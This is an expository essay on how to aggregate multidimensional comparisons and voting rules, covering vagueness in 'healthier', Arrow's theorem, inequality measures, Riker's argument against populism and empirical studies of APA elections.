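| | Heart | Muscles and joints | Freedom from disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Bill | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Bill is healthier than Suzy if we go by the majority of dimensions, because he scores higher on two of the three. Suzy is healthier if we add the scores (18 to 17), but Bill is healthier if we multiply them (175 to 162), because one very low score, such as Suzy's 3, lowers a product more than a sum. A cautious rule counts one person as at least as healthy as another only if he or she does at least as well on every dimension, so it doesn't rank Bill and Suzy. By all four methods, Bill is healthier than someone who scores 4, 4 and 6.

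Someone who prefers adding the scores still has to choose weights. Suzy leads by four points on the heart and trails by two on joints and one on disease. She is healthier overall if the heart carries more than a third of the total weight, however the rest is split, and Bill is healthier if it carries less than a fifth. So among cardiologists it may be determinate that Suzy is healthier, even though Bill beats her on two dimensions.

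D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that "healthier" is vague in the same way as "tall", and they ask us to imagine a long series of Suzys who differ only in the state of their hearts, each slightly better than the last. The first is clearly not healthier than Bill and the last clearly is, but no single step seems to make the difference. Weights can reproduce this pattern. Let *h* be Suzy's heart score, and let the heart count *k* times as much as each other dimension. Adding puts her ahead when *k*(*h* − 5) > 3, which is to say when

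> *h* > 5 + 3/*k*.

To be healthier than Bill, Suzy needs more than 8 if the weights are equal and more than 6.5 if the heart counts double. If the context allows every *k* from 1 to 2, she is determinately healthier than Bill if she is above 8, determinately not healthier if she is at 6.5 or below, and a borderline case if she is in between.

An older theory, developed by the philosopher Hans Kamp in the 1970s, defines comparisons of health using the plain adjective "healthy". One person is at least as healthy as another if every precise meaning of "healthy" that applies to the second also applies to the first. If some precise meanings apply only to Suzy and others only to Bill, it is false that either is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this theory treats every such conflict as a gap in the ranking, so the comparison itself can never be vague. Their theory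 also allows gaps, since an admissible function may return an incomplete ranking, but it distinguishes them from disagreement among functions.

### Arrow's conditions with dimensions for voters

D'Ambrosio and Hedden then use Arrow's theorem to ask how many functions are admissible for a typical adjective. Arrow's conditions carry over easily when dimensions replace voters and people replace options. For example, unanimity now means that if Suzy beats Bill on every dimension, she must be healthier overall, and the ban on dictators means that no single dimension may always prevail. Another background assumption is that each dimension supplies only an order, so rescaling its scores without changing their order must leave the overall ranking unchanged.

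With at least three people to compare and finitely many dimensions, no function satisfies all of this. If the conditions really governed "healthier", people could be healthier in this or that respect but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that implausible, because people use the word overall without trouble. They consider dropping the condition that a function must handle every combination of scores, since nobody may ever combine superb verbal intelligence with hopeless spatial reasoning, but weaker versions of that condition still lead to impossibilities. The other ways out allow the functions already tried on Suzy and Bill:

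| Condition given up | Function it allows | Suzy and Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Majority of dimensions | Bill is healthier |
| Completeness | Strong Pareto: at least as good on every dimension | Unranked |
| Order-only scores, in favour of comparable units | Weighted sums | Depends on the weights |
| Order-only scores, in favour of a true zero | Weighted products | Depends on the exponents |

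May's theorem singles out majority rule, and a theorem of Weymark's singles out the strong Pareto rule, each under certain further conditions. If either theorem's conditions held for "healthier", exactly one function would be admissible and the comparison would be sharp. But both theorems require anonymity, the condition that all dimensions count alike. Fairness justifies this condition for voters but not for dimensions of health, where the heart may reasonably count for more than a knee. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also doubt that "healthier" leaves as many cases incomparable as strong Pareto would, and most philosophers reject the cycles that majority rule can produce.

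The remaining option is to use richer scores. Suppose the doctor changes the units for freedom from disease, which makes every score on that dimension ten times as large. Bill now has the higher sum, 80 to 72, although nobody's health has changed. His product is still higher by the same ratio. If she instead adds ten points to every original score, Suzy's sum remains one point higher, but her product is now higher too, 3,952 to 3,825. Adding scores therefore makes sense only if units are comparable across dimensions, and multiplying them only if zero means none of the quantity, as it does for mass or length.

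Neither kind of scale fixes the weights or exponents, so infinitely many functions remain admissible. D'Ambrosio and Hedden tentatively conclude that this makes most multidimensional comparisons vague.

The dimensions of one concept may also be measured on different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the example of a person's welfare, where pleasure might have a true zero while the contemplation of beauty might allow only a ranking. An impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya threatens any overall comparison in such cases. One could discard the extra information about pleasure, which is wasteful, or invent some for beauty by giving each option its Borda score on that dimension, which is arbitrary. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of how measurement constrains aggregation, but they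 don't propose an aggregation function of their own.

Grinsell (2017), in *Semantic Indecision*, makes the bolder claim that Arrow's theorem explains why words like "healthy" are vague. He points out that a small change in one voter's ranking can abruptly change a collective decision. In one of his examples, five voters rank four options, and the Condorcet winner changes from *x* to *z* when one voter swaps her bottom two. Vague words also seem to combine many small steps with an eventual jump. Each person in a line can look as healthy as the next, even though the first and last plainly differ in health. Grinsell presents his explanation as compatible with supervaluationism and its main rivals.

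D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that Grinsell treats two kinds of indifference as one. Arrow's theorem concerns the transitive relation *exactly as healthy as*, but the chain depends on *indistinguishable in health from*, which isn't transitive. *Multidimensional Vagueness* (2018), a conference abstract, adds that an earlier version of Grinsell's theory relied on anonymity and required ordinary speakers to be aware of the jumps. These objections don't affect the more modest use of Arrow's theorem, as a way to count admissible functions.

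### Incomes and Lorenz curves

Economists had an example of agreement among measures decades earlier. Sen's 1973 proposal for comparing income distributions built on a theorem that Anthony Atkinson published in 1970. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently reached similar ideas a year before Atkinson (Aaberge and colleagues, 2017).

*The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, by Schwartz and Winship, sets three conditions on a measure of inequality. The measure must fall when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one, as long as the recipient does not end up the richer of the two. It must stay the same when two identical populations are merged, and when everyone's income is multiplied by the same factor. The three towns below each have four residents and a total income of 200.

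| | Incomes | Poorest one | Poorest two | Poorest three | Coefficient of variation | Gini | Atkinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 0.447 | 0.25 | 0.115 |
| Town B | 30, 30, 70, 70 | 30 | 60 | 130 | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| Town C | 30, 30, 50, 90 | 30 | 60 | 110 | 0.490 | 0.25 | 0.103 |

The middle columns give the combined income of the poorest one, two and three residents. Plotted as shares of the total, they form the town's Lorenz curve. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the Gini coefficient measures how far the Lorenz curve lies below the line of perfect equality. Atkinson's index is the share of total income that a town could give up without loss of welfare if it divided the rest equally. Its parameter for how much inequality matters is set to 1 here.

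Town B's curve is never below A's or C's, and B is the most equal town by all three measures. The curves of A and C cross because C's poorest resident has more than A's, but C's poorest three together have less than A's. C is more unequal than A by the coefficient of variation, less unequal by Atkinson's index, and equally unequal by the Gini coefficient.

This is an instance of a general result. If one curve is somewhere above another and nowhere below it, every measure that meets the three conditions ranks the first distribution as more equal. Schwartz and Winship, citing Atkinson's article, report that if the curves cross, at least two such measures rank the distributions differently. So if all measures that meet the conditions are admissible, drawing the two curves shows whether they all agree, much as the top-*k* counts show whether all positional scoring rules agree.

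*Reducing Inequalities Among Unequals* lists other ways to reach such a verdict. One is to check whether one place has a lower poverty gap, the total amount by which the poor fall short of a poverty line, wherever the line is set. Neither town A nor town C passes this test. With the line at 30, the gap is 10 in A and 0 in C, but with the line at 60, it is 60 in A and 70 in C.

The core can be small in practice. Schwartz and Winship compared Simon Kuznets's income figures for twelve countries around 1950 and found that the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 pairs. The poorest fifth received 7.8 per cent of all income in India and 3.2 per cent in Sweden, while the richest twentieth received 33.5 per cent in India and 20.1 per cent in Sweden. India is more unequal than Sweden on Atkinson's index when the parameter is 0.5 (0.188 to 0.156), but Sweden is more unequal when the parameter is 2, which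 gives more weight to the poor (0.540 to 0.397).

### What makes a rule admissible

The theory of inequality shows how axioms can be used to choose among measures. Economists had often measured inequality by the standard deviation of the logarithm of income. Schwartz and Winship imagine nine people with one dollar each and a tenth with a million. If the millionaire gives half the fortune to one of the others, this measure rises from 1.80 to 2.28. Because it violates the transfers condition, they reject it as a measure of inequality, despite its convenient statistical properties.

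For voting, unanimity has the best claim to this role. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call it "almost incontestable". Plurality rankings can violate it, as the case with the unanimous favourite *d* showed, and so can rankings by order of elimination in a runoff. This is a principled reason to drop all three first-place rankings for Malkevitch's 55 voters, which leaves the nine comparisons that Borda and the majority agree on.

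But the axiom doesn't exclude rules that are close to plurality. A scoring rule that gives 100, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points respects unanimity, and for those voters it produces the same ranking as plurality, with A first on 1,800 points and E last on 710. Excluding it requires a more contestable axiom, such as a ban on electing Condorcet losers.

Axioms are even less help in ruling out dictatorship. The rule "the group prefers whatever Ann prefers" respects unanimity, satisfies independence and always gives a complete, transitive ranking, while Borda and Copeland don't meet all of these conditions. Only an axiom aimed at dictatorship, such as non-dictatorship or anonymity, excludes it. Excluding it matters because if there were one admissible dictatorship for each voter, the core would contain only the comparisons on which all voters agree. Similarly, if every set of non-negative weights is admissible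 for "healthier", all the weight can go on any one dimension, so the core contains only the comparisons on which all dimensions agree.

Sen (1999) warned in his Nobel lecture that a set of axioms strong enough to leave a single rule must be close to a set that no rule satisfies, since each added axiom eliminates more rules and the next may eliminate the last. The axioms may also be controversial. The economist Hugh Dalton, whose 1920 work underlies the modern theory of inequality, thought that raising all incomes by the same proportion made a society more unequal, contrary to the third condition above.

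Another approach is to look at how people talk. This supports plurality, since many people would say that a town's favourite restaurant is the one that the most residents name first. But it also admits some dictatorships. "The firm prefers the older candidate" can be true because the owner does, whatever the staff think. One can reply that such a sentence describes who has authority in the firm and doesn't combine anyone's preferences, but that reply excludes dictatorships for a reason other than usage.

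Usage can also conflict with axioms. The linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that people count as intelligent if they pass a threshold on enough dimensions, and tentatively that one person is at least as intelligent as another if they pass at least as many thresholds. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that two people who pass exactly the same thresholds would then count as equally intelligent, even if one scores higher on every dimension. Plurality has the same flaw. If speakers did count this way, a purely descriptive theory would have to accept the result. D'Ambrosio and Hedden allow that a theory of aggregation may describe how people use a word, prescribe how they should use it, or do some of both.

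The purpose of a comparison is the most definite guide to which weighting to use. A doctor deciding which of two patients can safely have an anaesthetic may care about little except the heart and lungs, so a near-dictatorship of one dimension is reasonable. A festival looking for the film with the most devoted following has good reason to count first places, but a family choosing a film that everyone has to sit through does not. A dictatorship of one *person* is harder to justify this way. A crew in a storm may need a captain whose word is final, which gives them a reason to obey her but no reason to think they share her preferences.

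Judging voting rules by the purpose of the comparison has two drawbacks. "The group prefers *a*" is incomplete until someone states that purpose, and people may be tempted to choose the purpose after seeing the results. Agreeing on axioms before the count can limit the second problem. It would be sensible to exclude rules that break unanimity or treat voters unequally, and then narrow the rest using a purpose stated in advance, though this will often leave more than one rule.

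### If "admissible" is vague too

Suppose doubling the weight of the heart is clearly acceptable, multiplying it by ten clearly isn't, and tripling it is doubtful. If Suzy's heart scores 6.2, then with an upper limit of 2 she is determinately not healthier than Bill. With a limit of 3, the cutoff for that weighting falls to 6 and she becomes a borderline case. It is therefore unclear whether she is a borderline case, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

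A supervaluationist can apply the same method again and call a comparison securely determinate if it is determinate on every acceptable way of choosing the set of admissible functions. But "acceptable" is also vague, and the regress has no obvious end. This is tolerable for height, because each new doubt affects only a few people near the borderline, and a man of two metres is tall at every level.

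The problem can be much worse for voting rules. Plurality is either on the list or off it, and for the 55 voters that one decision can empty the core. Someone who can't say whether plurality is admissible therefore can't say whether that group has any determinate preferences. The test is still useful when every rule on a generous list agrees on a comparison, because doubts about whether some of those rules belong there don't affect the result. When a comparison depends on excluding one doubtful rule, the honest course is to name that rule along with the result.

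### Hidden facts and real gaps

An epistemicist would say that the heart has an exact weight in the meaning of "healthier", perhaps 1.37 times that of the joints, but that nobody can discover it. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's framework can accommodate this view if the admissible functions are those that nobody can know to be wrong. The core then contains what can be known. In practice, the epistemicist and the supervaluationist would accept the same list of secure comparisons.

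They differ over the remaining cases. If one function is correct, it makes sense to ask how probable it is that Suzy is healthier, and to act on the likelier answer. If no single function is correct, there may be no correct answer to assign a probability to. Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic intact, but it is as hard to explain how usage could settle on a number like 1.37 as it is to explain how usage could favor Borda over Copeland.

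Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue instead, in *The Case for Comparability* (2023), that of any two people who have some degree of health, one is at least as healthy as the other. On their view, apparent gaps in the ranking are cases where it is vague who is healthier. D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour this position but don't build it into their theory.

John Broome had earlier given an argument in this direction, which Piggins and Salles reconstruct. Suppose there is a range of heart scores with hard indeterminacy, where it is false that Bill is healthier and false that Suzy is. The upper edge of that range should be blurred, like other edges of this kind, so for some scores it is false that Bill is healthier but *not* false that Suzy is. Broome thinks Suzy must then be healthier, because one claim is false and its rival isn't. He calls this the collapsing principle. But if she is healthier,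 those scores aren't part of a blurred edge. A range with hard indeterminacy would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, and Broome concludes that the whole range is vague instead. The weak point is the collapsing principle, which the philosopher Erik Carlson rejects.

Ruth Chang draws a third conclusion from the same cases, that the two options may be "on a par", a positive relation distinct from being better, worse or equal. She argues that a slight improvement can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so the options in the disputed range must still be comparable somehow. Piggins and Salles answer that if "comparable" is vague, her argument fails in the same way as reasoning by small steps about who is "tall". Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity precisely using a set of permissible preference orderings. Two options are on a par if one ordering ranks the first higher and another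 ranks the second higher, which is the situation in which admissible rules conflict.

People who believe in full comparability can accept the agreed core as a list of what is *determinately* true. They would reject Sen's further step of treating it as the group's actual ranking, with gaps where the rules disagree. The arithmetic is compatible with both readings, so the choice between them rests on arguments like Broome's.

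### Counting the rules that agree

A degree theorist would assign a degree of truth to claims about a group's preference instead of requiring all the rules to agree. For the five voters in the first example, three of the four rules rank *a* above *b*, so "the group prefers *a* to *b*" might be three-quarters true. This is more informative than "indeterminate" because it would distinguish a case where only one rule differs from an even split.

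Counting the rules that support a claim avoids Fine's objection about the pink and red blob, a standard complaint against degrees of truth. In the usual fuzzy logic, as Piggins and Salles explain, "and" takes the lower of two degrees, which would make it one-quarter true that the group prefers *a* to *b* and also *b* to *a*. Under counting, this combined claim scores zero because no single rule supports both halves.

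Near-duplicate rules would distort a degree of truth based on counting rules, just as they distort a majority of rules. Weights vary continuously, so there is no list of them to count. Suppose Suzy's heart score is 7 and the heart counts *k* times as much as each other dimension, with *k* between 1 and 3. She is healthier than Bill if *k* is over 1.5, which covers three-quarters of the range. We can also describe the same weightings by how much each other dimension counts relative to the heart, from 1/3 to 1. She is healthier if that number is under 2/3, which covers half the range. The degree of truth is therefore 0.75 or 0.5, depending on how we write the weights. Unanimity gives the same answer either way.

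### How groups differ from bodies

"Healthier" is vague because the dimensions of health can be weighted in many ways, and fairness doesn't determine which weighting is right. Fairness does require that voters count equally, so nobody can defend a ranking of candidates by claiming that Ann's ballot matters more than the others. This requirement, called anonymity, rules out most of the weightings that would make a group's preference vague in the same way.

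But ballots also lack the information needed for weighted sums. A ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, and Sen points out that votes offer no direct way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. He thinks rough comparisons are often possible by other means. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even without an exact exchange rate between his pleasure and theirs. With such evidence, a planner could use a range of exchange rates and keep the verdicts that hold under all of them, but those verdicts would concern people's welfare rather than the preferences on their ballots.

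Voting theorists who can't use strengths of preference often give up independence instead, as in the Borda count. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find independence rather plausible for adjectives, and it is hard to see why Suzy should stop being healthier than Bill because a third patient's joints got worse. The case for letting a third option matter, which Borda's defenders make, is stronger for ballots.

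Disagreement also has different consequences in the two cases. Two friends who weigh heart and joint health differently can disagree about who is healthier, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden would say that neither need be making an obvious mistake. The friends don't have to settle the question, but a committee that has to fill a post does. If it picks *a* when another admissible rule favours *b*, the members who wanted *b* have to accept the choice.

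## Riker's argument that there is no will of the people

William Riker, an American political scientist who brought social choice theory into the study of elections, thought politicians gave an empty reason when they told the losers of a vote to accept the result as the will of the people, as they often do. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he attacked populism, which he defined as the view that voting reveals a popular will and that laws should express it. Populism fails, he wrote, "merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). Riker still thought elections worth holding because they let voters throw out bad rulers.

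One strand of his case concerns conflict between voting rules:

1. Different voting rules can give different results from the same individual preferences.
2. Every rule violates some reasonable standard of fairness, so no rule is uniquely right.
3. The result therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on what people want.
4. So there is no will of the people for a law to express.

Riker wrote that even if Zeus knew every voter's true tastes, he could not predict the group's choice without knowing the method of counting. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, quotes this passage and describes one of Riker's real examples, in which scientists ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft. Two voting methods picked one set of trajectories, two others picked a second set, and plurality would have picked a third.

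### Cycles, agendas and strategic votes

Riker also argued from majority cycles, agenda control and strategic voting, but voting rules can conflict without any of these. In Malkevitch's example, the majority preferences of the 55 voters contain no cycle, the list of candidates is fixed and everyone votes sincerely, yet five rules elect five different candidates.

An example in Dowding (2006), *Can Populism Be Defended?*, helps distinguish the arguments. A caterer will serve only one kind of drink to five guests from a business school and four teetotal theologians.

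| Guests | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 from business | beer, coffee, water, tea, milk, pop |
| 4 theologians | coffee, water, tea, milk, pop, beer |

Beer beats every other drink by five votes to four, but coffee wins under Borda, with 40 points to beer's 25. So far this is only a conflict between rules. Suppose the guests have agreed to use Borda, and an organiser who wants alcohol adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business guests rank all four just below beer, and the theologians rank them last. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, so the organiser has changed the result through agenda control. If the theologians notice, they can vote strategically by reversing the order of the alcoholic drinks on their ballots, so that beer comes last. Coffee then wins again, by 56 to 45.

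Agenda control and strategic voting make it hard to tell from the result of a vote what people want. In a passage quoted in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, Riker went further and called both manipulated and unmanipulated outcomes meaningless, since nobody can tell them apart. Dowding compares this to concluding that you can never know what your wife has just said because you missed it once, though he doesn't think Riker's main claim depends on the mistake. The argument is about evidence, so it wouldn't apply to an observer who already knew everyone's preferences. A majority cycle is a different problem, in which a single method, head-to-head voting, fails to give a consistent ranking.

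### A partial will

The agreement test is consistent with the first three steps of Riker's argument but not the fourth. Suppose Borda and head-to-head majority are the admissible rules for the nine guests and the original six drinks. The two rules agree about 13 of the 15 pairs of drinks. They disagree about beer and coffee, and about beer and water, where Borda puts water ahead by 31 points to 25. If the caterer serves tea, the guests can fairly complain that as a group they preferred coffee, but there is no fact about whether they preferred coffee to beer.

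Riker needs a further premise to reach his stronger conclusion. He could require a will to be complete, so that a group with no settled preference between even one pair of options has no will at all. But we don't require this of individuals. Someone who can't decide between two job offers may still clearly prefer either of them to unemployment.

Riker could also admit so many voting rules that they don't all agree on how any two options compare. This works for the 55 voters if plurality is admissible, and he would then be right that this electorate has no collective will. It can't work for the nine guests as long as every admissible rule respects unanimity, because all nine rank coffee above tea.

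Or he could show that real electorates usually resemble the 55 voters. In his own summary, which Kurrild-Klitgaard quotes, he makes the weaker claim that the result is "sometimes" an artifact of the method and that we usually can't know when. If voters submit full rankings, anyone can find out by counting them under each rule. But if voters mark only one name, the electorate may have a partial will without anyone being able to tell which part is determinate.

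Riker's argument is stronger against a populist who claims that the *winner* embodies the popular will. That claim requires the voting rules to agree on the winner, and the thirteen comparisons between drinks on which they do agree don't settle which drink wins. An organiser who serves beer after a majority vote has followed the rule, but he can't claim that beer was determinately what the guests wanted most.

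### Are conflicts too rare to matter?

The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied to Riker at length in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and returned to the subject in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009). He holds that the common voting rules diverge in contrived examples but tend to agree when applied to real voters' preferences. If the data support this, most electorates have a large agreed core, and Riker's first step is true but seldom important.

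Mackie also explains the agreement. Infinitely many aggregation rules are possible, and many are silly or evil, such as letting the Central Committee of the Communist Party decide everything. The dozen or so rules that democrats find useful are all meant to give everyone's view equal weight and to produce an outcome as close as practicable to what the most individuals would choose. Mackie calls the second aim centrality.

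These aims could serve as conditions on admissible rules, but rules that meet them could still choose different winners. In Mackie's own example with 100 voters, as in the one with five, the majority's first choice is everyone else's last, and Borda elects an option that nobody ranks below second. It is hard to see how centrality could be used to choose between these two options.

How often the conflicts occur may also depend on what people are voting about. Ingham considers a legislature dividing a budget among three categories, which can be done in infinitely many ways. Suppose each member likes compromises, in the sense that if she finds one division at least as good as another, she prefers a mixture of the two to the second. Then a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and where one does, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can eliminate it. Without a Condorcet winner, even defenders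 of majority rule have several rankings to choose from.

Mackie replies to such results that the Borda count and majority voting by strategic voters both select an option near the centre of the members' ideal points. If he is right, the legislature could determinately reject the extreme budgets without having a determinate favourite among the moderate ones.

### Votes as evidence

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn offered a different reply in *Democracy and social choice* (1986). In Mackie's summary, they argue that Riker assumed populists define the general will as the result of a vote. A populist can instead hold that the general will is an independent standard, such as the common good, and that voting gives imperfect evidence of it. On this view, two voting rules can give different results even if there is a general will, just as two thermometers can give different readings of the same temperature.

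This reply treats the popular will less as a preference than as a standard of correctness, like the truth about a defendant's guilt, so conflict between rules is a sign of ignorance. It therefore works only for populists who believe in such a standard. Mackie adds that Riker could grant the standard and still deny that any voting rule tracks it. But Coleman and Ferejohn also allow that voting may sometimes point to a limited range of outcomes, and that some questions may have no correct answer. On those questions, their view comes close to the idea of a partial will.

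### Why rarity may be beside the point

Mackie's reply depends on how often the problems occur. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that frequency is irrelevant to the populist principle that an election outcome is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people. This principle also applies to elections that never took place, so an imaginary election can refute it.

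In Ingham's example, a left-wing, a moderate and a right-wing candidate are standing, and the voters split into three equal camps whose rankings produce a majority cycle. Whoever wins, two-thirds of the voters prefer the same rival. If the will of the people is whatever a majority prefers, no candidate can win legitimately, even though everyone is well informed and decent, the campaign is honest and the count is accurate. Ingham concludes that the principle is mistaken. This combination of rankings may be improbable, but a large electorate already contains people with each ranking, and discussion could in principle change how many hold each one.

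Arrow's theorem is an obstacle to saving the principle with a better definition of the popular will. Ingham treats a definition as a function that takes everyone's rankings and returns the people's comparisons. The function should respect unanimity and have no dictator. Ingham also defends independence, arguing that "the people prefer *x* to *y*" is supposed to describe citizens' attitudes to *x* and *y*, not other options. By the theorem, any function that meets these conditions gives intransitive comparisons for some profile of rankings.

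Intransitivity alone isn't fatal, since there may still be an option that the people consider no worse than any other. Related theorems remove much of this hope. Suppose the function treats citizens alike and options alike, never counts added support against an option, and looks only at which citizens prefer *x* to *y*. It must then work by a quota, so that the people prefer *x* to *y* when at least *q* of the *n* citizens do. For any quota short of unanimity, there is a profile in which every option is worse than some other, provided that the number of options *k* satisfies

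> *k* ≥ 1/(1 − *q*/*n*).

Four candidates are enough to produce a cycle under a three-quarters quota. If equal quarters of the electorate rank them *A, B, C, D*; *B, C, D, A*; *C, D, A, B*; and *D, A, B, C*, then three-quarters prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, *C* to *D*, and *D* to *A*.

The agreed core can leave options uncompared, so it is not a function of this kind. Ingham considers incomplete wills and finds that they don't help. If the people have no will on some question, no outcome can express one, and every winner still violates the principle.

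That is right about the principle as stated, but a populist who thinks the people have a partial will can adopt a weaker principle, that an outcome is illegitimate if the people determinately prefer another feasible outcome. At least one option always satisfies this principle if some admissible rule never produces cycles, because that rule makes every comparison in the core, so the core has no cycles either. But the weaker principle may forbid very little. If plurality is admissible, the 55 voters could legitimately elect any of the five candidates.

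Ingham's defence of independence is a more serious problem for the agreement test. With Borda among the admissible rules, the 55 voters can come to have a determinate preference for E over D merely by ranking C lower. Ingham suspects that calling this the popular will would be false advertising. Defenders of Borda, including Donald Saari, disagree.

### Whatever the rule selects

Proceduralists about group preference avoid indeterminacy altogether by holding that a group prefers whatever its adopted rule selects. Dowding finds a similar position among the targets of Riker's book, a weak form of populism that treats the winner under the rules in force as the general will. Conflict between rules doesn't undermine this position, because the group uses only one rule, so Riker had to attack it with an argument about manipulation.

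This view fits the way people talk about organisations. If a club votes by plurality to hold its dinner in June, the secretary can write that the club prefers June, and nobody will object that July would have won under the Borda count. The view also gives the losers a reason to accept the result, at least if they agreed to the rule beforehand.

But as Ingham points out, "the people prefer L" doesn't mean the same thing as "the rule ranks L first." Many democratic theorists believe in voting rules and reject all talk of a popular will, and they don't contradict themselves. Suppose Malkevitch's voters use plurality and elect A, whom 37 of the 55 rank last. They then switch to Borda, which elects D, though nobody has changed their mind about the candidates. A proceduralist has to say that the group used to prefer A and now prefers D, but it is more natural to say that the group has changed its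 decision. The rule in force can settle what a group decides and what its members must go along with, even when the group's preference is indeterminate.

Humanity has no constitution and no adopted rule for combining billions of people's rankings. The United Nations has voting rules, but its members are states. A proceduralist must therefore say that humanity prefers nothing, even if every living person prefers peace to nuclear war. By the agreement test, humanity would then have a determinate preference for peace, because every admissible rule that respects unanimity would rank peace above nuclear war. The proceduralist can reply that humanity is too disorganised to have preferences, and that talk of them is only a loose way of describing individuals. This reply is consistent, but it leaves unanswered the question of what humanity prefers, which people do ask.

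The proceduralist has more trouble with a group that is still choosing its rule. Suppose the 55 voters have to pick one of the five rules that gave them five winners, and each voter ranks the rules by the candidates they would elect. The 18 voters who like A best put plurality first because it elects A, then Borda because it elects D, and so on. The profile of rankings over rules then has exactly the same shape as the profile over candidates, so each rule selects itself. The proceduralist can't say which rule the group prefers until one is in force, and any of the five would select itself once in force. With all five rules admissible, the agreement test does give an answer, which is that it is indeterminate which rule the group most prefers, though this won't help the voters choose.

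### What a legislature intended

For about a century, American courts read statutes by asking what the legislature intended. From the 1980s, critics of this practice used social choice theory to argue that there is no clear way to combine many legislators' intentions into one. Grinsell replies that if this made legislative intent meaningless, "healthy" would be meaningless too, since there are many ways to combine the condition of the heart, joints and other parts of the body into an overall judgment of health. Yet judges interpret such words in wills and contracts all the time. To decide whether a lawyer's fee is "reasonable", one federal appeals court considers twelve factors with no assigned weights, including the time required, the difficulty of the questions and the customary fee.

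Courts sometimes find a law too vague to apply. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed a fifteen-year minimum sentence on some felons caught with firearms. That part required judges to estimate the risk of injury in an imagined "ordinary case" of a crime. But the Court did not conclude that every vague word in a statute is useless.

Legislative intent can be clear in the same piecemeal way. *United States v. Granderson* (1994) concerned a man who was given five years' probation for an offense that carried up to six months in prison. He violated his probation, and the statute called for at least one-third of his "original sentence". The natural reading was twenty months of probation, which would have punished the violation with a lighter sentence. The Court rejected this reading as absurd. It is hard to think of a reasonable way of combining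 legislators' aims under which they wanted that result.

Grinsell's parallel requires only that there are many reasonable ways to weigh the dimensions of health, not that his theory that Arrow's theorem explains vagueness is right. It is less effective against a complaint about agenda control by Kenneth Shepsle, a former student of Riker's. Committee chairs and other agenda setters decide what comes to a vote and in what order, so a court can't easily separate the majority's wishes from the agenda setters' tactics. The legislators never wrote down their rankings, so a judge can't recover them the way a doctor who is unsure about Suzy's heart can examine it.

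## How often rules disagree in real elections

Mackie's reply to Riker assumes that real voters seldom produce profiles like that of the 55 voters. Checking this requires ballots that show more than a first choice. Researchers have often used ballots from the American Psychological Association (APA), whose members elect a president by ranking five candidates. PrefLib's *APA Election Data (00028)* (2017) covers the twelve elections from 1998 to 2009, each with between 13,318 and 20,239 voters, who could rank as many of the five candidates as they liked.

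### The psychologists' presidents

*Social choice observed* (Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs, 1984) examined five earlier APA elections. A companion paper, *An empirical study of some election systems* (Coombs, Cohen and Chamberlin, 1984), compared how often different systems selected the Condorcet winner. It also measured how far apart the systems' results were, using the Kemeny metric, which counts the pairs of candidates that two rankings order differently. In each election the results fell along a single line. A system's place on that line depended largely on how much weight it gave to the spread of a candidate's positions across the ballots. That spread also distinguishes the polarising *a* from the compromise *b* in the five-voter example.

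Regenwetter, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, applied Condorcet's method, Borda and plurality to four APA elections and found strong statistical support for agreement among them. Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), in *Consensus in organizations*, extended the comparison to twelve elections and seven rules, adding instant runoff, the two-candidate runoff, Coombs's method and antiplurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. They found almost no evidence of majority cycles, and the rules agreed well, especially about the best and worst candidates. Popova (2012), in *The robust beauty of APA presidential elections*, reports that across thirteen elections the same seven rules frequently agreed on the full ranking as well as on the winner, though the agreed core requires more than frequent agreement.

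In *Behavioural social choice*, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues point out that these rules might also agree or disagree by luck, because chance affects who turns out, how they mark their ballots and how officials count them. Popova therefore used bootstrapping. A computer draws a new electorate at random from the real ballots, returning each ballot before the next draw, and applies every rule again. After many repetitions, the agreement proved to be a stable feature of how the psychologists voted. Popov and colleagues found that it held up even in fairly small redrawn electorates.

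The 2007 election, the smallest of the twelve, is an example of disagreement between the rules. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) gives its totals. James Bray won under instant runoff, had the most first places and beat every rival head to head. Borda picked a different candidate, whom the data do not name. The letters below follow the order of the candidates in the data.

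| | First places | Ballots listing the candidate | Borda, 5 points to 1 | Borda, 4 points to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bray | 4,126 | 10,710 | 39,424 | 28,714 |
| C | 3,929 | 10,914 | 39,518 | 28,604 |
| D | 1,838 | 9,936 | 32,605 | 22,669 |
| E | 2,029 | 9,990 | 30,500 | 20,510 |
| A | 1,396 | 9,302 | 23,469 | 14,167 |

Calia and colleagues gave five points for a first place, down to one for a fifth, and none to a candidate left off the ballot. Using a scale from four to zero instead would matter only on partial ballots, where the five-to-one scale gives each listed candidate an extra point over those left off. Because C was on 204 more ballots than Bray, C leads by 94 points on the five-to-one scale but trails by 110 on the four-to-zero scale.

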